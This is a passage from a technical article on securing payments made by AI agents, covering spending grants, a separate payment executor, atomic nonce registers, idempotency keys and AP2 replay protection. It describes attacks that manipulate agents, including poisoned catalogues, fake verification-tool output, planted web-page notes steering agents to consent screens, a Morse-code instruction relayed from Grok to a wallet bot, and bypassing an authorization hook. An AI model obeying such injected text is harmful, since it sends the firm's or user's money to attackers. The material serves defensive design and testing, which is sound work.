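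The last of these fixes is the most valuable because it would work even if the attacker had already fooled every agent. But the surface needs the $50 limit in order to enforce it, and the limit shouldn't come from the agent. The user could enter it directly on the surface. For a business purchase, the issuer can read it from the purchase order. A spending grant would also have prevented the payee from being left open, since a request with no payee is incomplete.

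### The other four demonstrations

| Attack | How it works | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | A competitor gives its tool nearly the same name as the real quote tool, collects live transaction identifiers and uses them to call functions reserved for the credential provider. | Tie each tool to one server, and require callers to sign with their identity and role. |
| Credential theft | A merchant looks up a rival's transaction references in a shared store and receives the rival's customers' payment tokens. | Label every entry with its owner, and check the caller against it. |
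| Downgrade | An attacker advertises an address that differs from the genuine one by one character, and the agent falls back to version 0.1 with its weaker defences. | Require an exact match, and stop if there isn't one. |
| False risk data | A fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent and reports that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. | Accept risk data only with a signature from an authorized source. |

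These attacks show that the authorization can fail at points the user never sees. For example, better approval screens wouldn't have prevented the theft from the shared store.

The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The camera attack needs a weakened prompt, a dishonest catalogue, control of a tool server and detailed knowledge of the agent. The researchers didn't test whether banks or card networks would catch the resulting payments, and other deployments may not share the testbed's weaknesses.

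The ratings also call for some caution, because they assume that no defences are in place and one person assigned the original scores. Eight other experts later rated a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band. That is good agreement, although a score of 7.2 is only just above the threshold. To check the list itself, the researchers ran an automated tool based on a different method. It found no new threats and missed 16 of their 48, all of which two outside reviewers accepted as valid.

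Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that searches AP2 systems for these weaknesses. It found all six that they tested for in the design with a shared tool server, but only three of five in the design with teams of agents. One of the two it missed was the poisoning of what an agent reads, which the camera attack depends on, so a clean scan doesn't prove that the approval process is safe.

### Approval by a person or by a policy

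Most current products require a person's approval for every purchase. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an assistant for small businesses, needs the owner's approval each time, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. When Stripe launched the agent wallet in April 2026, it planned to loosen this rule by letting people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises the option of approving a budget and leaving the rest to the agent. Exame described this option in October as a future function.

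The usual objection to asking every time is that people who receive many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. This is plausible, but no one seems to have done a good study of how carefully people review payments by AI agents, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Louck and colleagues measured how often one rule would ask users for confirmation. The rule applies whenever the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one matching the request. It flagged all 68 carts corrupted by the false claims used in the test. The researchers also tried it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It interrupted all 16 with no stated budget and none of the 8 with one. A budget therefore removes many unnecessary questions, although a merchant could presumably still steer the agent to a more expensive product within it. No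 users answered the questions in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the rule fails if users approve automatically.

Suppose the firm pays 1,200 bills a year, of which 1,000 are under $500. At two minutes a bill, the bookkeeper's time on the small ones costs $2,000 a year. If a policy approves 900 of those because they match the firm's records, the firm saves $1,800 a year, and the bookkeeper reviews about one bill per working day instead of five. The lighter workload may matter more than the savings, because it gives the bookkeeper time to ask whether the brochures arrived.

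Four false bills for $499 each would wipe out the policy's saving. A supplier or an attacker could also split a large bill into several small ones, so the firm needs a cap on the total. Automatic approval below a threshold still seems better than asking a person about every bill, provided that it covers only known suppliers with unchanged accounts and matching purchase orders. Code is better than a tired bookkeeper at comparing account numbers, so it should also check large bills before a person sees them. The bookkeeper should spend the time on new suppliers, missing orders and unusual prices, which the records don't settle.

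### A forged invoice with Northgate's name on it

All of this fails if someone changes the records themselves. Suppose a thief has been reading Northgate's email and knows the firm is expecting invoice 4417. The thief sends the firm a copy with the right number, brochures and total but a new bank account, and adds a note claiming that Northgate has changed banks. Someone at the firm then enters the new account for supplier 118 in the directory.

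The agent now requests a grant, and every check passes. The total matches the purchase order, nobody has paid the invoice, and the account matches the directory. The bookkeeper recognises the job and approves the request. The issuer signs a grant for $1,840.00 to that account, and the executor pays it once, on time. The payment goes to the thief, so the firm still owes Northgate the full amount.

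A fixed list of payees is a strong defence until someone changes it. Louck and colleagues tested AP2's allowed-payee limit on 634 cases in which merchant text had redirected a payment. The limit rejected every one because the attacker's identifier wasn't on the list. It would not stop the thief in the Northgate case, who gets onto the list first.

A signed order would help if it included the bank account and the firm already had Northgate's public key, since the thief couldn't produce the signature. But many small suppliers will keep sending PDFs, so the firm still has to verify the change by calling a number already on file, not by replying to the email, which the thief may answer. The firm should keep the new account inactive until Northgate confirms it.

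The agent should not be able to change the payee's account details itself. This matters in products that handle both recipients and payments. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes one tool for setting up recipients and another for sending money, each with its own permission. By default, a person must approve any action that moves real money, but someone who approves a payment to "Northgate Print" may not notice that the agent created the recipient that morning. The firm can let the agent send money without letting it set up recipients. The approval screen should also show when the account last changed.

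If twelve suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes 15 minutes of the bookkeeper's time, the calls cost the firm $180. Preventing one theft the size of invoice 4417 would pay for ten years of calls. The firm will notice the delays more than the expense. If Northgate really has changed banks and nobody answers the phone until Monday, a bill due on Friday will be paid late. The firm will be tempted to make an exception when a supplier says the payment is urgent, but a thief posing as the supplier will also say it is urgent.

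## Paying through a separate executor

Once the issuer has signed the grant for invoice 4417, only the executor can send Northgate the $1,840.00, because it alone has a payment credential, such as the key to the firm's bank account. The executor runs no language model. The agent sends it the grant's identifier and a signature proving that the agent is the permitted redeemer. The executor then reads the payee and the amount from the grant on file.

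The agent's beliefs then matter much less because, as with the request for a grant, it has nowhere to enter a different bank account. The request to redeem the grant shouldn't have a field for a payment reference either. Northgate uses the reference to work out which bill the firm has paid, so an agent that could choose the reference could put the $1,840.00 towards the older invoice that the firm disputes.

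### The executor's checks

```
redeem(grant_id, proof):
    grant = grant_on_file(grant_id)
    order = order_on_file(grant_id)
    require issuer_signature_valid(grant)
    require all_fields_present_and_known(grant)
    require proof_signed_by(grant.redeemer)
    require grant.start <= now < grant.expiry
    require not revoked(grant)
    require digest(order) == grant.order_digest
    require directory_lists(grant.payee)
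    require mark_used(grant.nonce)
    result = pay(grant.payer, grant.payee, grant.amount,
                 grant.currency, order.invoice_number)
    return signed_receipt(grant, result)
```

Here `require` means that the executor refuses if the condition is false or if it can't check it. The executor checks the signature first because it can't rely on the other fields until it knows that the issuer wrote them. It marks the grant as used only after every other check passes, so that someone who knows only the identifier can't use up the grant with a bad request. The marking has to be a single indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. If the connection to the bank drops after the executor has called `pay`, Northgate may already have the money, so the grant has to stay marked as used until the executor finds out whether the payment went through.

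*ActWithin* describes a similar sequence. Its executor verifies the signature, exact terms, dates and payment identifier, then checks that the funds and remaining allowance are sufficient. It handles competing requests one at a time, and a failed check changes no balance or counter.

Refusing on every error can delay legitimate payments. If the supplier directory is down on Friday afternoon, Northgate doesn't get paid on Friday. The firm can still make an urgent payment by hand. That is better than having the executor skip the directory check whenever the directory is slow, because an attacker who knew about that exception would try to slow the directory down.

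The Open Agent Passport (OAP), a published specification for checking an agent's actions before they happen, has the same rule. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, specifies that the software must deny an action if it can't reach the authorization service or find a policy that covers the action. Operators may override this during development, and the log records the override. A payment executor is safer without that option, because somebody will eventually forget to switch it off. Speed isn't a good reason to skip checks, since the median OAP decision took 53 milliseconds on the server, excluding network time.

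### Hiding the key is only half the job

Many agents can read the credentials they use. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read and in the agents' own working folders. Anthropic used to run the code that its model Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the agent weaker credentials, but that would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them. Instead, it moved the credentials to a vault outside the container. A proxy, a program that passes requests on, now fetches the credential and calls the outside service.

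*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a similar product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code can read only a list of connector names, so the agent has no secret to send to a stranger's server. The vault attaches each secret only to requests for the host registered with that connector.

This kind of proxy isn't enough for payments. Suppose the registered host is the firm's bank. The agent writes a request to pay $9,000.00 to a thief, the proxy adds the key, and the bank pays. The thief gets the money without ever having the key. *Caging the Agents* acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the proxy, and adds limits on the rate, destination and size of requests. None of these limits would stop a single request to the firm's bank that names the wrong account. Unlike a credential proxy, an executor writes the payment request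 itself, from the grant.

### Where to put the executor

The firm could run the executor on its own server as a gateway between the agent and the bank, or rely on a payment processor, a card issuer or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and can control funds there).

| Place | What it can compare with the payment | Whom the firm has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company gateway | The grant, the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier directory | The firm's own administrators and developers |
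| Payment processor | The seller, a maximum amount, the currency and an expiry time | The processor, and whoever at the firm can create payment tokens |
| Card issuer | The merchant, the amount and the card's settings | The issuer, and whoever writes the program that approves charges |
| Smart contract | The recipient, the amount and the exact instruction | The contract's programmers, anyone who can change it, and the holder of the issuer's signing key |

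A gateway takes the most work, because the firm has to secure the server, and an administrator who can log in to it can pay anyone. It is also the only one of the four that would normally have the purchase order.

A processor saves the firm from holding card details. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent's side creates a shared payment token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time, and can revoke it whenever it wants. The seller uses the token to take the payment and never sees the card number. The token is close to a grant if the issuer creates it. But Stripe's guide describes the agent creating the token and setting its limits, and if the language model can do that, it can also choose a different seller and a higher maximum. The firm should therefore keep the Stripe account's key in the issuer.

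Card issuers can decide on each charge as it arrives. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers single-use virtual cards and sends every attempted charge to the business's software to approve or decline. The software can check the grant first, although the charge probably won't include the invoice. The business is responsible for this software, including any bug that makes it approve every charge.

A smart contract applies the rules in code, so the firm doesn't need to trust an operator to apply them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends keeping permanent master keys out of the program that runs the agent and having the account enforce spending limits and lists of recipients. *ActWithin* tested stricter rules with software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker. One component fixed the recipient, amount and instruction of each transfer, and another prevented a second payment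 for the same item. On a local test system with no real money, all 37 approved plans of eight payments each went through, and a rejected payment left the balances and counters unchanged. However, a contract can't phone Northgate or read a purchase order, and the firm usually can't reverse a mistaken transfer.

Payment protocols often divide the executor's work among several parties. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes credential providers, processors and settlement systems that each help authorize, verify or settle a payment. In AP2, the merchant checks the authorization for the purchase, the credential provider and the card network check the authorization to pay, and the merchant's processor checks the limits on the payment credential. A firm using this arrangement has to know which party checks each term, because each party could assume that another has done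 it.

For a firm that pays most of its bills by bank transfer, a gateway seems best. Sellers that accept only cards are harder to pay this way because, even if the gateway obtains a single-use card, ordinary code has to fill in every seller's checkout form. This is presumably why Stripe's Link wallet gives the card number to the agent. Stripe warns that printing the number on screen can leave it in the model's context and in logs, and advises writing it to a file that only the current user can open. This keeps the number out of the logs, but an agent running as that user can still open the file. If the number is stolen, a single-use card limits the theft to one charge.

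### Other routes to the money

A perfect executor achieves little if the agent can pay some other way.

A browser agent acts through the user's logged-in sessions, so if the firm's account at an online shop has a stored card, the agent can buy with one click without needing the card number. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows how a web page can exploit such a session. In one test case, the user asked only for a summary of a billing update. A note planted on the page said that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and suggested choosing the default positive option on the next screen, which was a consent page on a different site. Notes like this led agents to authorize access that the task had never mentioned. A browser may also autofill stored details into form fields that the user can't see, as *LoginTrap* (2026) notes, citing earlier research. The agent should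 have a separate browser profile with no stored cards and no logins to shops that have one on file.

**Keys in files.** *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers for agents, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI tools installed there to search for them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that coding agents pass the credentials in their environment variables and configuration files to every tool and sub-agent they start. Even without an attacker, an agent might use such a key because it is the quickest way to pay a bill.

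Ganesan's remedy is a separate program that keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs only for agents it started. Nobody has built the full design yet. For payments, the firm can use a simpler setup, with the executor running on a different machine under an account the agent can't log in to.

The firm may connect its agent to the executor but forget that the agent has other ways to pay, such as issuing refunds, approving expenses or messaging another agent that has a wallet. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok. The attacker raised Grok's permissions by sending its wallet a membership token, then asked it to decode a Morse code message containing a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.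 A check on the recipient and amount could have caught the transfer regardless of how the request was worded, but only if Bankrbot's payments had gone through that check.

A login that lets an agent read invoices may also let it pay them. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), an agent's session credential allows it to review invoices and propose payments, but the system rejects that credential as authority to pay.

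An agent can also commit the firm's money without paying anyone. If Northgate gives the firm 30 days' credit and accepts orders by email, an agent with an email account can order another 4,000 brochures, and the firm will owe a further $1,840.00. The executor can refuse to pay, but Northgate will have printed the brochures in good faith. The firm should tell its suppliers that an order needs a purchase order number, and not let the agent create those numbers.

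Suppose the bookkeeper approves the grant on Wednesday, a thief gets the directory entry for supplier 118 changed on Thursday, and the agent redeems the grant on Friday. If the grant contained only the supplier number, the executor would look up the account on Friday and pay the thief. When the grant contains the account number, the executor uses the directory only to check that it lists the same account. If the accounts differ, the executor refuses to pay and someone at the firm calls Northgate.

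The same problem can occur at the bank. Many banks let customers store payees and pay them by nickname. If an executor pays "Northgate" this way, anyone who can edit the list can change where the money goes. The executor should therefore send the full account number with every payment. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements for AP2 say that registry records and connection settings must stay authentic after setup, so in practice someone has to guard them.

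The firm can test for forgotten payment routes by cancelling every grant, giving the agent its usual tools and logins, and telling it to pay a $1.00 bill to a test account by any means it can find. If the dollar arrives, the agent has another way to pay. A failed attempt doesn't prove that no other route exists, so the firm should also search the agent's files and browser for credentials. The testers of Corvic's vault searched environment variables, twelve common locations for credential files, and the addresses from which cloud servers get their keys.

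### The APort Vault experiment

The best evidence for checking payments outside the model comes from *APort Vault*, published in September 2026. It compares what happens when the same attack reaches the same agent with and without a deterministic check. Uchi Uchibeke, who wrote the paper and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark, also founded APort Technologies, which develops the authorization layer tested. The main results are counts of transfers in the logs, and Uchibeke has released the data and scoring code so others can check them.

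The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into sending money where it shouldn't. They made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions, nearly all within one week in March. Uchibeke then replayed every attempt against 14 models from 8 companies in a simulated bank. Some runs used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole series. In half of the planned runs, the agent's transfers went straight through, while in the other half an implementation of OAP compared each transfer with a signed "passport" listing what the agent may do. Of the 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

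The contest had five levels, each with its own policy.

| Level | Permitted recipients | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 |
| 2 | Three listed recipients | $2,500 |
| 3 | One listed recipient | $500 |
| 4 | One listed recipient, with an audit code | $1,000 |
| 5 | Nobody | None |

Levels 2 to 4 are the useful comparison because their policies allow some payments and forbid others. At these levels, the agent paid a recipient who wasn't permitted in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in 0 of 69,297 runs with it.

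*APort Vault* treats each source session as one observation because runs based on one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The runs with the check came from 790 sessions and had no failures. The usual statistical rule for zero failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/790, or 0.38% per session, at 95% confidence.

Even without the check, the models refused most of these attacks, or at least didn't send money to the wrong place. The failure rate was 0.18%, and five of the 14 models had no failures. The 140 failures came from 24 sessions, one of which accounted for 67. A firm that picks one of those five models probably still needs the check. The attackers were competing for a small prize, with most of the money reserved for Level 5, and a thief after a real company's bank account might try harder.

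The most successful trick, used in 103 attempts, was to include fake output from the bank's tool for verifying recipients, showing that the attackers' recipient had already been approved. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations without the check, this trick produced 111 forbidden transfers across seven models. With the check it produced none, because OAP compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

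Three of those seven models had no complete set of full-conversation runs with the check, so the two totals don't cover quite the same attacks. The fairer comparison uses only the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method that Uchibeke ran both ways. Across those combinations, there were 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it.

Level 5 also had no payments with the check in 20,109 runs, but this was by design, since its passport allowed none. The model was even told to call the transfer tool and that a guard would stop it. Uchibeke's earlier paper contrasts attackers' 74.6% success rate at Level 1 with 0% at Level 5, but the difference mostly reflects the policies, since Level 1 allowed payments to anyone.

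The experiment also assumed that the check would run. OAP normally works through a hook, a point at which the agent's software must ask for a decision before it uses a tool. Uchibeke acknowledges that someone who controls that software can bypass the hook. If the payment key is stored there too, the attacker can pay anyone. If a separate executor holds the key instead, taking over the agent's software doesn't give the attacker the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a competing design, also points out that OAP authenticates the agent's passport but not the person behind each message.

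### What a grant for each payment would have changed

The check at Levels 2 to 4 enforced lists of recipients and caps on amounts, and the agent could keep paying within those limits. In 25,370 of the 69,297 runs with the check, the agent made at least one payment. The check denied only 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined, including 148 because the recipient wasn't on the list.

Most of the payments came from Level 4, where the models requested a transfer in 79.4% of runs without the check. That rate doesn't measure how often attackers fooled the models, because the agent's instructions at Level 4 were to make documented transfers to one approved address. The transaction history included earlier payments to that address, and the verification tool confirmed it. Nearly all the requests named the approved recipient, and money went to anyone else in only 25 of 34,972 runs.

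It also doesn't show that the payments were proper. Every request came from someone trying to misuse the agent, and nobody checked whether the bank owed the recipient anything. A recipient list can't establish whether a payment is owed. If Northgate were the only approved payee, a dishonest Northgate employee could persuade the firm's agent to pay $1,000 for brochures that nobody had ordered. The payment would satisfy the list and the cap, and the employee could try again the next day.

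Under a grant system, the executor would have refused each of those payments unless the issuer had specifically approved it. With a single live grant for $1,840.00, the dishonest employee could at most get the agent to pay invoice 4417 sooner than the firm intended, and only within the grant's validity window. A second payment would need a second grant, and the issuer would find no purchase order for it.

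Grants would not necessarily have stopped all 25,370. The simulated bank had no invoices or purchase orders, so there is no way to tell which payments an issuer would have approved. The attackers would also have tried instead to make the agent request grants for false bills. Their success would then have depended on the issuer's records and on how carefully someone read the approval screen, neither of which the experiment included. The experiment also had no honest customers, so it can't show how often a check would block a legitimate payment.

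## Making sure a grant is used only once

A grant for invoice 4417 limits the firm's loss to $1,840.00 only if the executor pays it only once. The signature can't ensure this, because it shows only that the issuer wrote the terms and that nobody has changed them, which is also true of an exact copy. The grant expires on Friday, so if the firm approves it on Wednesday, a copy can pass both the signature and expiry checks for two days. To refuse the copy, the executor needs its own record of the grants it has already accepted.

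Security engineers call the second use of such a grant a replay. Many replays don't involve an attacker:

- The agent redeems the grant, gets no answer within ten seconds and tries again, although the first payment went through.
- The firm runs two copies of the executor to get through the end of the month, and both pick up the same request.
- A developer looking for a bug reruns yesterday's traffic from a log that contains live grants.

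Others are deliberate:

- Someone with access to the logs copies the grant and submits it.
- An attacker who controls the agent redeems the grant twice.
- A merchant that has received a signed authorization presents it to another merchant or processor.

The permitted-redeemer field stops someone who reads the logs from using the grant, because they don't have the agent's secret key. It doesn't stop the agent itself from using the grant again when it retries a request.

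### Checking and marking in one operation

The executor can detect a reused grant by its nonce, as long as all copies of the executor share one register.

1. The issuer generates a long random nonce, writes it into the grant and adds it to the register with the state "issued".
2. When the agent redeems the grant, the executor checks the signature, the terms and the dates.
3. The executor sends the register a single command, which changes the state to "reserved" only if it is still "issued".
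4. The register handles commands for the same nonce one at a time. The first changes one row, and any later one changes none.
5. The executor pays only if its own command changed a row.

In SQL, the usual language for databases, the command is short:

```
UPDATE grants SET state = 'reserved'
WHERE nonce = :nonce AND state = 'issued'
```

Programmers call this operation atomic because nothing can happen between the check and the change. An alternative is to read the nonce's state with one command and, if it is unused, mark it as used with a second. The table shows what happens under each method when two copies of the executor, A and B, receive invoice 4417's grant at the same time.

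| Time | Separate read and write | Atomic operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A and B receive the request. | A and B receive the request. |
| 1 ms | A reads the register and finds the nonce unused. | A's command changes the nonce to "reserved". |
| 2 ms | B reads the register and finds the nonce unused. | B's command changes nothing. |
| 5 ms | A marks the nonce as used. | A learns that its command changed one row. |
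| 6 ms | B marks the nonce as used. | B learns that its command changed no rows, and refuses. |
| 8 ms | A sends Northgate $1,840.00. | A sends Northgate $1,840.00. |
| 9 ms | B sends Northgate $1,840.00. | |
| Total paid | $3,680.00 | $1,840.00 |

When the read and the write are separate commands, A and B can both use the grant if B reads the register in the 4 ms between A's read and A's write. A test that sends one request at a time will never find this bug. The firm should submit one grant from fifty workers at once, using the bank's test system, and count the payments.

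The nonce identifies a grant, not a purchase, so the register will accept two different grants for the same invoice, and the issuer has to prevent this.

### When the executor crashes

The register determines which copy of the executor pays, but the payment happens at a bank, outside the firm's database, so the executor can crash between marking the grant as used and paying. If it marks the grant first and crashes before contacting the bank, Northgate gets nothing and the grant is used up. If it pays first and crashes before marking the grant, the agent's next attempt pays Northgate again, for a total of $3,680.00. One of these errors is possible in either order unless the system can record the nonce and move the money in one transaction, as some blockchain contracts can.

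Marking the grant as used before paying is better, because Northgate will ask about a missing payment but may not mention an extra one, which the firm would have to recover. The executor should save its progress in the register so that the payment isn't lost altogether.

| State | What it means | What the executor does after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | Nobody has redeemed the grant. | Accepts a valid request. |
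| Reserved | The executor has claimed the grant but hasn't contacted the bank. | Continues with the payment. |
| Submitted | The executor has sent the payment or was about to. | Changes the state to "unknown". |
| Settled | The bank has confirmed the payment. | Returns the original receipt if the agent asks again. |
| Failed | The bank has confirmed that it didn't pay and won't. | Refuses the grant, and the issuer may create another. |
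| Unknown | The executor can't tell whether the bank paid. | Asks the bank before doing anything else. |

The executor has to write "submitted" before it contacts the bank. Otherwise, a crash just after the payment would leave the grant in "reserved", and the restarted executor would pay again.

Marking a grant "reserved" does not completely prevent a double payment. A copy of the executor that seems to have crashed may only be slow. If another copy takes over its work and the slow one then resumes, both could submit the payment. The executor therefore also attaches an idempotency key to the payment request, so that the processor returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

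The executor should derive the idempotency key from the grant's nonce, so that every attempt to use the grant has the same key. If it generates a random key for each attempt, the processor will treat every retry as a new payment. The agent shouldn't be able to choose the key either, because it could retry with a different key and be charged again.

An idempotency key doesn't replace the register. It works only at the processor that received the first request, so an executor that can pay by card or by bank transfer could use one grant for both. Processors also delete old keys. If a processor deletes them after 24 hours, a payment sent on Wednesday and retried on Friday will go through twice. Some banks don't accept keys. The executor then has to look for invoice 4417 in the account's transactions, and even if it isn't there, the transfer may still be on its way.

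### Finding out before issuing another grant

Suppose the bank stops responding just after the executor submits a payment. The bill still appears unpaid and is due that day, so the agent asks for another grant. The new grant would have a new nonce, from which the executor would derive a new idempotency key, so neither the register nor the processor would detect that the second payment is a repeat.

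The issuer has to catch this. When it looks up invoice 4417 in the payment history, it should treat "reserved", "submitted" and "unknown" as possible payments and refuse the request. It can issue a new grant once the bank has confirmed that the first payment failed and can't still go through. The bookkeeper has to follow the same rule when paying by hand, or they could pay Northgate a second time.

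Waiting for the bank could make the payment late. If the bank can't answer until Monday, the firm may have to apologize to Northgate or pay a late fee, but that usually costs less than recovering $1,840.00.

AP2 has a similar rule for open mandates. After signing a closed mandate, the agent must not sign another that overlaps with it until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2's receipts have only two statuses, success and error, so a processor should wait until it knows the outcome before signing one. If it sends an error receipt whenever a request times out, the agent is free to pay again while the original payment may still be in progress.

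### The eBay study of AP2

The most detailed test of replay protection for agent payments is in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, which four eBay researchers published in February 2026. They observed that AP2 required checks on signatures and expiry times but didn't require anyone to keep a record of used mandates.

| Threat | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Same-context replay | An attacker or a badly configured scheduler submits a mandate several times for the same purchase. |
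| Cross-context replay | Someone diverts a mandate to a different task or merchant. |
| Misuse after context leakage | Details such as the items or the budget leak, and an attacker uses the leaked material to replay or redirect the mandate. |
| Replay from monitoring data | Someone collects valid mandates from debug logs or traces and submits them. |

The researchers built a verifier that sits between the agents and the merchant or payment processor. It adds two checks to AP2's own. The first uses a context hash, which is a SHA-256 hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope of the permitted action. The signed mandate contains this hash. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes the hash from the actual circumstances, such as which agent has logged in and which merchant it is trying to pay, and rejects the request if the two hashes differ.

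The other check uses a register of nonces. In one atomic step, the verifier looks for the nonce in the register and adds it only if it isn't already there. Each entry expires after a set time, normally 60 seconds. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the request without trying a weaker method.

The researchers sent simulated agent traffic through the verifier to a mock merchant. They wrote a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times. They also ran ablations, testing each new check without the other.

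| Checks | Same-context replay | Cross-context replay | Redirected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| With the context hash | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| With the nonce register | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The nonce register presumably fails to stop diverted mandates because the attacker diverts them before their first use, when the nonce is still new. The context hash fails to stop a simple repeat because the agent, task and merchant are all correct. In a test of context leakage with a sample of 5,000, the full verifier stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate requests.

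We can learn little from these results about how often replays succeed in practice. The experiment was a simulation, and every attack succeeded against the baseline because the researchers had built it without the checks that would have stopped the attacks. They took this to be AP2 as written, but a real processor may have protections that the specification doesn't require. They also studied a version of AP2 that Google revised two months later. The ablation still shows that a designer needs both kinds of check. The payee, permitted redeemer and order digest in a spending grant already cover most of what the context hash does.

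The researchers say that their verifier doesn't require a new mandate format, but it reads the context hash from inside the mandate, so someone must add the hash before the mandate is signed. Their algorithm also ends once it accepts the request. It marks the nonce as used before forwarding the payment, which is the safer order, but it has no procedure for a crash after that point. They acknowledge that the verifier can't help when an attacker has manipulated the agent into obtaining a genuine mandate for the wrong purchase.

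### Speed and memory

The verifier took about 3.8 ms per request at 10,000 transactions per second. The detailed breakdown adds up to 3.72 ms, with 2.51 ms for checking the signature, 1.01 ms for the register and 0.20 ms for the context hash. AP2 already requires the signature check, so the extra protection took about 1.2 ms. The total rose by 0.02 ms as the load increased from 100 to 10,000 requests per second. A register in a distant data centre would be slower, but a firm paying suppliers won't notice a few milliseconds.

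The researchers also concluded that the register's memory use depends on peak concurrency, not on the number of past transactions. The register never needed more than about 12 MB, whether it kept nonces for 5, 30, 60 or 300 seconds. However, each test lasted only ten seconds, so no nonces expired in the tests with the three longer periods, and the register held about 100,000 at the end of each.

Those figures work out to about 120 bytes per nonce. At a steady 10,000 requests per second, a 60-second register would need about 72 MB and a 300-second register about 360 MB. An ordinary server can handle either, so the paper's conclusion that the register doesn't have to grow forever still holds in practice. The register's size depends on the traffic rate and how long it keeps each nonce.

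### The nonce and audience in AP2 version 0.2

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol added support for purchases while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. This made replay protection more important, because there may be nobody watching for a second charge.

In AP2's examples, the wrapper that holds a closed mandate's nonce also identifies the recipient, in a value called `aud` (short for "audience"). The checkout mandate's audience is "merchant" and the payment mandate's is "credential-provider", and each mandate has its own nonce. Because these are roles rather than specific companies, the audience can't distinguish Northgate from its competitors if every shop accepts "merchant". The payee field and the hash of the order still can, but an implementation should also put the company's unique identifier in the audience.

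Both values come from SD-JWT, the token format that AP2 uses. The standard for this format, from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, requires the wrapper to contain a nonce and an audience, and a recipient that relies on the wrapper must check both. The standard doesn't specify who chooses the nonce. IETF's *SPICE SD-CWT* (2024), a draft for a related format, recommends that the recipient supply it, unless another part of the system prevents replay. The recipient can then delete each nonce after accepting it once, whereas if the agent chooses the nonce, the recipient has to remember every nonce it has seen.

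AP2 verifies an open mandate and its matching closed mandate using the rules in Oliver's *Delegate SD-JWT* (2026), a Google draft with an expiry date of 23 October. The draft requires the closed mandate to contain a nonce and an audience, but its numbered verification steps call for checking them only when the chain ends with an extra token that proves possession of a key. AP2's sample chains don't have this token, and for such chains the draft leaves the check to the recipient's policy. A developer who follows only the numbered steps could therefore skip the check.

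Checking every nonce doesn't stop an agent from using an open mandate twice, because the agent signs the closed mandates itself and can sign another with a new nonce. AP2 forbids the agent from signing another until it has a rejection receipt, and suggests putting ordinary code in control of the signing key. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, which is surprisingly weak for a protocol that treats the agent as a potential attacker. With a spending grant, the issuer chooses the nonce, and the agent can't produce another.

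A credential provider could close this gap by recording which open mandates it has accepted, identifying each by a hash of only the content that the user signed. It shouldn't use `sd_hash`, the value that ties the closed mandate to the open one, because that hash also covers the details the agent chooses to reveal. If the user has approved three printers, the agent could reveal Northgate the first time and another printer the second time, and the same open mandate would produce different hashes.

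AP2 doesn't specify a shared register, and adding one would be hard because the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's processor may all need to verify the same payment mandate for a single purchase. If they shared a simple list of used nonces, the first company's check would mark the nonce as used and the others would refuse the mandate. Each company needs its own entry, and the company that moves the money has to make the final check.

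EMVCo, the body that manages the specifications behind chip cards, has proposed a broader system called "Intent Services", through which payment companies could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorized. EMVCo designed it mainly for lasting authorizations, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, but it could presumably also record that a one-off purchase is complete. The proposal is still a draft, and public comments closed only on 30 September 2026.

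### Registers in more than one region

One database is enough for a firm like this one. A payment company with data centres in Virginia and Frankfurt may want a register in both, so that it can keep working if one fails. Suppose each data centre updates its own register and then copies the change to the other, which takes 50 ms. If an attacker redeems a grant in both places within those 50 ms, the nonce is still unused in each register, so the company pays twice even though the operation is atomic in each data centre.

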